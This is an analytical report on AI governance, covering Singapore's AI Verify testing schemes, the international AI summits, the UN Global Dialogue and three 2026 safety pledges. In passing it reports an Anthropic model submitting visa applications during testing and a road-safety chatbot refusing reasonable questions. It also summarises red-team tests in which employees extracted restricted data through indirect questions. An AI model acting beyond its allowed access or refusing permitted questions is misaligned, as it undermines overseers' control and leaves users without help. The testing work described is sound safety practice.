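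In 2025 the coalition and AiNed merged to form AIC4NL. The government gave it the task of accelerating AI development and use and encouraging responsible, human-centred AI, in a paper published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). The coalition's aims had been much the same before the merger. Unlike the American consortium, the Dutch coalition never had a safety mandate to lose. The EU's AI Act applies to Dutch companies whatever the coalition recommends.

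### Ownership and votes in the AI Verify Foundation

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital and media sectors, wholly owns the nonprofit AI Verify Foundation, according to the foundation's *About the Foundation*. At its launch, the foundation had more than 60 general members and seven premier members: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the AI company Aicadium (Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Launches the AI Verify Foundation* (2023)), and none of the premier members represented civil society.

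Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one person to the governing committee, and only these representatives vote. They choose the chair, advise on strategy and set the direction of the foundation's products. The chair can appoint other people to the committee, but they can't vote, and neither can general members. The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise, so outsiders can't normally tell which company asked for a feature or opposed one.

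The committee aims for consensus but can decide by majority if two-thirds of the premier members' representatives are present. It had seven members at launch, so five made a quorum and three of those five could carry a decision. The six companies could have outvoted IMDA or amended the charter without its agreement. IBM owns Red Hat, so one corporate group had two of the seven votes.

These votes give companies less power than they seem to. The committee mostly advises, and under the charter, its members lack the legal rights that members of a Singaporean company normally have. IMDA, as owner, could presumably reject the committee's advice.

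### The toolkit and Project Moonshot

IMDA developed the AI Verify toolkit before it set up the AI Verify Foundation. The toolkit combines technical tests with a checklist about how a company builds and manages its AI. For one item in the foundation's testing framework, a company reports whether it tells users about a system's purpose, limitations and risks. It answers yes, no or not applicable, and explains its answer. Because companies assess themselves, a careless one could give itself a good report.

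Singapore Airlines tried an early version on Joey, a chatbot that answers employees' HR questions. The technical tests didn't support Joey's type of model, so the airline used the framework and the checklist where it could (AI Verify Foundation, *From beta testing to success*).

Project Moonshot is a later set of open-source tools for applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It supplies tests for IMDA's Starter Kit, a voluntary guide that initially covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and prompts meant to defeat a system's safeguards. The foundation releases the code under a licence that lets anyone use it, including critics of the companies on the foundation's committee. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) describes how a university and a small developer used Moonshot to evaluate a system that assesses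 the risks of student activities.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

From February to May 2025, the foundation and IMDA paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were in Singapore. The applications included a hospital's summaries of medical reports, a bank's email writer and an airport chatbot. Twelve were for internal users and five for the public or customers, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

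The deployers chose which risks mattered most. They chose inaccurate or incomplete answers for 15 applications, content safety and breaches of application-specific rules for nine each, unfair bias for five, and security for three. Letting deployers choose made the tests relevant to real products, although a company may worry more about its own reputation than about harm to people who aren't its customers.

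Some of the tests did address rights. MIND Interview, which sells software for screening job candidates, tested for bias with "impact ratios" by sex and race. An impact ratio is one group's pass rate divided by another's. If 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men passed, the ratio would be 0.75. A low ratio can help the company locate possible discrimination but doesn't prove it.

The pilot's main findings concerned testing methods. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data, and standard benchmarks were of little use for questions about a company's own documents. Most testers used one language model to grade another's answers, because people couldn't read them all. They found that these grading models needed careful instructions and regular comparison with human experts.

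The foundation can't say how many of the applications were safe, because neither it nor IMDA asked to see the test results. A few case studies give some idea. An insurer's public chatbot for road safety advice often invented facts and also refused reasonable questions about safety, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025). The testers could see only the chatbot's answers, so they struggled to work out why it failed.

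At Changi Airport, testers sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to the AskMax chatbot. They planned to test the chatbot, improve it and retest it, but the published case study gives no scores from either round. The testers also had no accepted threshold for calling a public chatbot robust enough (AI Verify Foundation, *AskMax*, 2025).

In a case study of a government health chatbot, testers marked answers from 1, for full compliance with a dangerous request, to 5, for a safe refusal that redirects the user. They warned that even a score of 4.9 could hide critical risks (the AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025)). For example, a chatbot that gave 39 perfect answers and one of the worst kind would average 4.9. At that rate, a service that received 10,000 dangerous requests a day would comply with 250 of them.

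Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, which is too few to find rare faults reliably. If a fault affects one answer in 1,000, then 300 independent tests have about a 26 percent chance of revealing it. Catching a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 99.99 percent confidence would take roughly 92,000 prompts, not the 10,000 or so given in a guest article in the pilot's report. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure would be about 63 percent. Companies that followed the article's advice would be too confident in a clean result.

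### How testing serves trade and adoption

The foundation and IMDA openly want testing to increase the use of AI. They began the pilot because they believed generative AI could greatly benefit society and the economy if organisations adopted it at scale. A bank may hesitate to launch a chatbot if it doesn't know how often the chatbot gives wrong advice. Once it has measured the errors, it can fix the worst of them and launch with more confidence, so the test protects customers and also helps the bank sell its service.

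Testing also helps trade, because a company that sells the same product in several countries would rather test it once than separately under each country's rules. IMDA aligned the AI Verify framework with principles from the EU and the OECD, and says it helps different countries' frameworks work together. It also wants to ensure that guidelines do not "inadvertently restrict innovation" (IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024)).

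Testing firms also gain customers when more companies have their products tested. In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit testers, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Accreditation could expose incompetent testers. It could also make testing a better business for firms such as AIDX, PwC and Resaro, which took part in the pilot and have expressed interest. But these firms also want clients to return, which may discourage harsh verdicts.

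Safety and adoption conflict when a test shows that a company shouldn't launch a profitable product. The AI Verify Foundation has no power to stop the launch. In its sandbox, the ongoing scheme that followed the pilot, test results stay between the company and its tester, and the company can keep regulators out (*Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2025). Confidentiality probably attracts companies that would otherwise avoid outside testers, but it also lets them ignore bad results without anyone else knowing.

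The pilot and the sandbox both focus on finished applications, not the general-purpose models inside them. This leaves out most work on catastrophic risks. It also means the foundation does not scrutinise the models sold by Google, Microsoft and IBM, which help direct it. There is no evidence that these companies asked for this limit. The foundation says other organisations were already testing models while few were testing the products built on them, which is a reasonable explanation.

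### Evidence that testing changed products

The best evidence comes from the sandbox. City Developments, a property company, had an internal chatbot that was supposed to restrict what each employee could see. The testing firm Knovel found that employees could sometimes get restricted information through indirect questions, and that the chatbot gave inconsistent figures. City Developments fixed both problems, and Knovel confirmed this in a second round of tests. But the new restrictions were so broad that the chatbot had stopped explaining how it reached its answers (the AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights*).

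Knovel found a similar trade-off in a voice chatbot that plays a patient for medical students at Nanyang Technological University. After the university made changes, the chatbot resisted manipulation better but became less stable in English and Chinese (the AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*).

The effects of the foundation's own tools were less direct. Singapore Airlines added checks at different stages of its AI development and improved the document describing its model, though it reported no change to Joey's answers. A team called CREX followed the Starter Kit when it linked its AI to a verified database of emission factors and added human checks. IMDA reports that the team saw improvements but had not yet formally tracked false statements.

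| Organisation | What changed | Method or tool | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| City Developments | Access controls and consistency of figures | Knovel's own platform | Chatbot stopped explaining its answers |
| Nanyang Technological University | Resistance to manipulation | Knovel's own platform | Less stable across two languages |
| Singapore Airlines | Development process and documentation | AI Verify | Technical tests didn't fit the model |
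| CREX | Verified data and human checks | Starter Kit | No formal count of false statements |

In the two cases with a second round of tests, then, the foundation helped mainly by running the scheme rather than supplying the software. That may still have mattered. Lee Gang, who runs the small developer that worked with Moonshot, told IMDA that perhaps only one AI provider in ten asks how to evaluate a system properly. If Lee is right, some participants would probably not have hired an outside tester without the scheme.

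By May 2026, the foundation counted 30 tested applications, matching the pilot's 17 plus 13 new ones. The companies volunteered, and the foundation published the case studies, so these examples probably look better than AI products in general. For a fairer test of the scheme, the foundation could publish anonymous totals of the serious faults testers found, the faults companies fixed, and the products they launched anyway.

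## The international AI summits

The international AI summits began as a small meeting about the dangers of advanced AI and grew into an event with hundreds of thousands of visitors. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Safety took up less of the agenda each time, possibly because the guest list grew. In July 2026 the United Nations held an even broader meeting, which helps to test that explanation.

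### Bletchley Park

The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* says Britain wanted to use the summit to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", and how countries could reduce them together. Four of the summit's five objectives concerned risk or safety. The fifth was to show how safe development would allow people to use AI for good. The government said it would concentrate on two dangers: misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological attack, and loss of control.

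About 150 people attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The UK government's guest list named 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, 27 other governments and seven multilateral organisations. Industry made up a third of the list. Half of the industry organisations were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

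The first-day programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) had eight roundtables on the risks of advanced AI and how to manage them, and one panel on AI in education. Only one roundtable dealt mainly with harms such as bias, inequality and election disruption. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports that trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because of its emphasis on future risks.

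All 28 governments present, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding promise to cooperate on AI risks. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies held a focused meeting and made a precise commitment to have states test the next generation of models before release. Four developers agreed to open their models to Britain's AI Safety Institute. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the institute access to a model before its release, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

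The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also lists more ambitious ideas that participants agreed to revisit in Korea and France. One was to presume some models dangerous until their developers prove them safe, so those models would have to pass "gates" before release. Others were to give voluntary promises legal force and to let governments test models during training. These ideas are a useful baseline for the later summits.

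### Seoul and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

South Korea, with Britain as co-host, gave its summit three aims: safety, innovation and inclusivity. Ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement the next day. China signed neither. The agenda was wider than at Bletchley Park, but the group of governments that signed was no larger.

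The summit's strongest text came from 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they promised to do the following:

1. Assess the risks of their most advanced models at every stage, from development to use.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable.
3. Explain which safeguards would keep each model below those thresholds.
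4. Not develop or deploy a model if the safeguards could not do so.

They also promised to publish a safety framework covering these steps before the summit in France, and to explain how outsiders such as governments and civil society take part in assessing risk. But companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They were still expected to give more detail to governments and other trusted bodies.

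Each company sets its own thresholds, which probably made the commitments easier to sign. Two companies could both keep them even if one refused to release a model that gave a novice any real help with a biological weapon, and the other refused only if the model could guide the novice through the whole process. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would need "other regulatory measures" to go with them, Computer Weekly reported.

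### The record on the Seoul commitments

Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai had also signed by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to MLex (2025). This brought the total to 20.

EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, an online reference page, lists 17 of the signatories, 11 of them with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. If the list is right, at least six of the 17 missed the Paris deadline. More may have missed it, because the page doesn't give publication dates. The missing frameworks probably matter most at Mistral and Zhipu, which build their own large general-purpose models.

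By 2026, there was still no official body checking compliance. Participants at a meeting held alongside the Delhi summit complained that no independent international institution had the mandate or capacity to do so (Tewari and Hickok, 2026, *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*). Law may have partly made up for this, since five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, but the Seoul promise is stronger than the code on public disclosure.

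Nobody has established whether the companies have kept their most important promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous. A company that has released every model it built may have had good safeguards, or it may have set lenient thresholds. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to see the company's test results from before each release and know whether it had changed its thresholds.

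### Paris

France named its meeting the AI Action Summit and organised it around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was covered mainly under trust in AI. President Emmanuel Macron also promoted €109 billion of planned investment in French AI at the summit. Participants came from more than 100 countries.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the main text, a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. This statement is separate from the Paris Call of November 2026, which the next section covers. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. According to Nawar in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, Washington thought the statement could lead to supranational constraints. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities,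 not its safety. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. Tougher language on security might have satisfied Britain, but any suggestion of international enforcement would have made the United States even less likely to sign.

### Delhi

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit, with the slogan "AI for All". About 118 countries took part, according to Daily Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. India also opened the summit to some 300,000 people, which a senior Indian official described as a deliberate effort to democratise it, according to Brookings, a US think tank. India had economic aims too, and Fortune (2026) reported that the summit ended with a $200 billion boost as well as a declaration.

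The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has seven themes, one of which is "Secure and Trusted AI". That section is about 100 words long and recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of tools and tests. The full declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, but never "safety", "risk" or "human rights". It includes none of the ambitious ideas from Bletchley Park.

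The embassy lists 87 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, and two international organisations as endorsers. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, later put the total at 91. About 30 participating countries are not on the embassy's list, but none of them is a leading AI power.

Companies made new commitments in Delhi to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems and to improve how they test models in different languages and settings. Time noted that these commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. They could still help safety a little, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil, but neither would require a company to withhold anything. The discussions were broader than the texts, and Brookings reports that several sessions dealt with safety and testing.

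| Summit | Participants | Safety's place in the programme | Main government text | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 150 people, 28 governments | 8 of 9 sessions on the first day | 28 countries signed | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | No more governments than at Bletchley Park | 1 of 3 aims | 10 countries and the EU adopted it | China |
| Paris, 2025 | People from over 100 countries | Mainly 1 of 5 themes | About 60 countries signed | United States, Britain |
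| Delhi, 2026 | About 118 countries, 300,000 visitors | 1 of 7 themes | 87 countries and 2 organisations endorsed it | None of the leading AI powers |

The third column compares sessions with aims and themes, so it shows the direction of the change better than its size. A theme's share of the headings can also differ from its share of the programme.

### Whether the guest list caused the change

Larger attendance may not explain why safety faded, although the table seems to suggest that it does. The agenda had already widened in Seoul, where the group of governments had not grown. The hosts also set their agendas before the guests arrived. Britain, for example, published its five objectives two months before the summit.

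The hosts' aims are a better explanation. Britain wanted to be the "geographical home" of AI safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted cheaper access to AI and recognition as an AI power. India's aims gave it a reason both to invite many more people and to devote most of the declaration to adoption, so the long guest list and the small place for safety could have had the same cause. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the series for its "host-driven agendas".

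Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, long after France had chosen the themes, so he can't be responsible for them. But his administration can explain the American refusal to sign in Paris, and probably some of the caution in Delhi. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said in Delhi: "We totally reject global governance of AI." Nawar argues that the United States could endorse the Delhi declaration because it was strictly voluntary. This fits Underdal's law, since India got an indispensable party to sign by asking very little of it.

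Competition between states probably made this worse. A government that hopes to attract developers from rival states has little reason to propose limits on those developers. But China signed the texts at Bletchley Park, Paris and Delhi, although Time reports that it was almost absent from the Delhi summit. Rivalry therefore didn't prevent joint texts, and its effect on their content is hard to separate from the effect of the hosts' wish for investment.

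Wider participation changed the arguments about what safety means. At the meeting alongside the Delhi summit, many participants, particularly from the Global South, thought of safety first as protection from harms already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation. Some warned that too much attention to frontier risks could hide these harms. The Delhi declaration contains nothing specific about either current harms or frontier risks, so it gives little sign that attention simply moved from one to the other. Another Brookings article argues that societal impact was never central to any of the summits and has now been sidelined.

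Large summits may still crowd out technical work, since officials have limited time. Velasco and colleagues, including Bengio, recommend two tracks so that a wider public can take part without displacing work on the most advanced models. If a future host kept a small safety track alongside a huge public event and the track produced strong commitments, that would be good evidence that size was not the main obstacle to such commitments.

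### The International AI Safety Report

One safety project, the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, continued throughout the series, led by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second followed in 2026, according to the law firm Wiggin. A panel with representatives from the participating countries advises the writers.

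IAPS's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* counts the report, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments among the series' early achievements, and attributes them to the summits' format and regular schedule. The report had an advantage over the declarations because its writers were independent. Governments had to agree on the wording of a declaration, but a reluctant government could object to a finding in the report and still not be able to remove it. The writers' independence also made the host's priorities matter less, and the report still covered loss of control and weapons in the year the Delhi declaration left them out.

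The report informs governments but doesn't oblige anyone to act, so it is a weaker safeguard than a kept promise not to release a dangerous model. It may still be more useful than a promise that nobody can check.

### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. Only the United States pushed back when the UN launched it that September, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Delegations from 163 countries took part in the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Estimates of the number of participants range from 2,200 (Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026) to more than 4,200 (EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance*, 2026). They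 came from more than 1,000 organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Inviting more participants did not push safety off the agenda at this meeting, which had a longer guest list than any of the summits. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of its four themes, a larger share than safety had in Delhi, and human rights was another. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety first among his four priorities. A new 40-member UN scientific panel, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

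UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging convergence identified by the two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include the safety of the most advanced models. Even the agreement on human rights looks limited. According to EJIL: Talk!, the EU, Australia and Uruguay stressed human rights, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention them, nor did the statements of Japan and Türkiye. Access to AI was the theme that states had most in common.

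Safety stayed on the agenda despite the broad membership, but that breadth limited what everyone could endorse. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) similarly argues that the Dialogue's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. The scientific panel could issue a clear warning because states did not have to approve it line by line.

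### The session on safe and secure AI

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, led the session on safety. The UN had framed it around "interoperability", or how different countries' rules can work together. Bogantes Zamora opened by saying the world needed a common way to prove that existing principles were being put into practice, rather than more principles. She proposed that countries agree on common terms, risk categories, documents and incident reports before the next Dialogue, without adopting the same laws.

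Matching one set of rules with another is difficult. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys told the session that his company had tried to use AI to do it. Transparency could mean an explainable model under an international standard but system logs and other evidence under the EU's AI Act, so a company that met one requirement would not necessarily meet the other.

According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Finlay drew five conclusions at the end:

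- People too often write safety frameworks without the evidence they need.
- Countries need a shared minimum standard, built on existing agreements such as the summit pledges.
- Compatible rules are necessary for safety but don't guarantee it.
- Countries outside the leading powers must help to shape the frameworks, and tests must cover more languages.
- Trust depends on independent testing, disclosure and incident reporting.

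Bogantes Zamora added that regulators from several countries could jointly supervise trials of an AI product before companies released it widely. In listing the session's conclusions, neither of them included a limit on what developers may release.

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who co-led the UN's dialogue on AI, asked for more when they wrote under their own names. In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, they wrote in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, and that they should also publish their safety protocols and report incidents. This proposal comes close to the "gates" that participants at Bletchley Park had put off almost three years earlier. It also goes beyond the Seoul commitments, under which each company chooses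 its own thresholds.

Their requests to the UN were more modest. They wanted a formal way for the scientific panel's findings to reach the diplomats before the next Dialogue, and a common safety baseline grounded in human rights law. They also asked for a trust fund, similar to the one for the UN's climate science panel, to pay for poorer countries, researchers and civil society groups to attend. They recommended starting the joint trials of AI products with a small group of countries that would share the results openly.

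The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva the same year. The Center on International Cooperation expects the Dialogue's new chairs to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas. A shared threshold for testing advanced models would be much harder to agree on than anything the first Dialogue produced.

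## Safety pledges written by narrow and broad groups

Between 29 September and 4 December 2026, leading AI companies signed or helped write three safety pledges. Six US companies signed the first with President Trump at the White House. Governments and companies from four continents backed the second in Paris. A British charity drafted the third, the Dumfries House Principles, after talks that also included academics and civil society.

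If breadth itself weakens a text, as Underdal's law suggests it does when every member must consent, the White House accord should require the most, because its group was the narrowest. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in all three pledges, so their general attitude to safety can't explain the differences between the texts.

### The White House accord

The companies that signed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). They called the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the audit reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).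 The accord also covers protection against AI systems gaining access they shouldn't have (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might later make sense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the time that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

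The original text had no dates, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December, at a meeting with the White House's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs:

- By 31 December 2026, each company must have an internal safety team and an external auditor.
- By 31 January 2027, it must have standards for its internal controls and a committee to review whether it is keeping the accord.

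LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that fails to meet its safety pledges.

The deadlines are in an odd order, since a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards the auditor will presumably use. The auditor could help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work.

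By the December meeting, the parties had also not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. One company could monitor for help with biological weapons and another only for hacking, and both could truthfully report that their controls work.

The task force may fill this gap. It adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). But it has 120 days to do its work, until about 12 February, which is after the companies' last deadline. It can act faster on a single failure. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

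### The Paris Declaration

President Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November, with about 50 participants, many of them on video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration. Its signatories were much more specific about danger than the White House signatories had been, naming cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over AI systems.

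They did not mention discrimination or privacy. The first list of supporters in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) had four civil society members, none of them a rights group. Three were AI safety organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, and the fourth was Ifri, a French foreign policy institute.

The full text, in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), mixes firm promises with very soft ones:

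- Developers "commit" to disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks.
- They also commit to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with "existing practices".
- They merely "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards, including from openly released models.
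- On serious incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting, but don't promise to report any.
- Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers, a subject on which the drafters of the EU's code of practice had softened a duty into an example.

The shutdown promise is the most concrete, and it covers models that the public never sees. But developers did not agree on when they would have to use the shutdown mechanism, so a company could build one and never use it. In Seoul, companies had at least promised to hold back a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

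The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise could be only as strong as each country's standards, and nearly empty in a country with none.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the text lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA's objection is right, because the text has no deadlines, no penalties and no body responsible for checking compliance. The signatories did agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare companies.

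The two versions of the supporter list allow a small test of whether broader support weakens a text. The Canadian version listed six governments and ten companies. The Dutch version, published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and left out the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation. It also added "verification" to the signatories' list of urgent priorities. The text therefore didn't get weaker with more governments, though the added word is in the introduction and creates no duty.

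The newcomers were also signing a text that others had already negotiated. Anyone who found it too strict could decline to sign. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting and then developed ten principles in confidential talks with participants. A royal official had said beforehand that the King would not give his own views (The Next Web, *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*). But the King urged the guests to keep the technology under human control, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026),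 and human accountability became one of the principles.

Most of the principles are too general to bind anyone. Four mainly concern precaution and call for prudence with the most advanced AI, accountable power, human accountability where the stakes are highest, and systems that are "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Three promote AI as an "essential engine of human progress" and a source of better work and education. The others concern fairness, service to people and the environment, and the physical world.

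The explanatory text is more useful. It includes a request for developers to address "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Each principle also has "practical implications", according to a Politico report cited in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. Children and vulnerable adults should have extra protection from manipulation. Neither the White House accord, as reported, nor the Paris text is as specific about people's rights.

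It isn't clear who has promised to follow the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to participants who contributed. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) says the document has no list of signatories. A company that took part could later say it had helped with a discussion and made no commitment.

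Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also supported the principles. But he told the BBC that recent cyberattacks and threats to encryption showed that companies can't go on acting as if they alone decide what happens.

### What breadth explains

| | White House accord | Paris Declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
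| Convener or drafter | White House, after talks with the companies | French presidency | Ditchley Foundation, in confidential talks |
| Signatories | President Trump and 6 companies | 9 governments and 9 companies on the Dutch list | No published list |
| Risks named | Unintended access to systems; "key areas" not fully defined | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control | Existential risks, manipulation, environmental damage |
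| Most specific duty | Hire an external auditor | Have a way to shut models down | Let people appeal to a human |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | None |
| Who checks | An auditor each company hires and a committee of its board | National authorities and outside evaluators, none of them named | Nobody |

The table only partly supports the breadth theory. The narrowest group's pledge has the clearest procedure and the only deadlines, but its duties concern how a company organises itself. A company could meet all of them on time and still release a model that its auditor considered dangerous. The broader Paris group named the dangers and promised a technical safeguard against one of them.

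The deadlines also favour narrow groups less than they seem to. The six companies set them nine weeks after signing, so neither the accord nor the Paris text had deadlines when it was signed. The Paris signatories could still add some, although 18 parties would probably need longer to do so than six did.

Counting signatories can mislead. The Paris group included many kinds of members, but not Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI, all of which had signed in Washington. In Underdal's terms, it had more members but lacked several that might be pivotal. Their absence may have made it easier to agree on a shutdown mechanism, although there is no evidence that any of them opposed one. Because they didn't sign, the promise doesn't cover their models.

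The conveners' different aims make it hard to isolate the effect of a group's breadth. The Trump administration wanted companies to police themselves and supported a rapid expansion of data centres. The Paris signatories wanted to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". Ditchley said it was not trying to prescribe a system of regulation, so it would probably have produced general principles even with six participants. Without earlier drafts, we also can't tell whether anyone removed a stronger clause from any of the three texts.

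In a better test, a small group would negotiate a text, and a larger group with the same convener and aim would then renegotiate it. If broader membership weakens safety pledges, the second version should be weaker, particularly in the clauses the new members disliked.

### The record of the 2023 White House commitments

The Biden administration unintentionally carried out part of that test. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, made matching ones that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). This more than doubled the number of signatories without changing the promises, but as in Paris, the newcomers could only accept or refuse a finished text.

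All 15 companies promised to test their products internally and externally before release, invest in cybersecurity, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. Apple joined them in 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving each company credit for conduct it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only a little over half.

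The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54 percent, so even the companies that disclosed something often left a lot out.

These scores depend on what companies disclose as well as what they do. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it would score zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences, but they can say that an outside firm has tested those defences without revealing how they work. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

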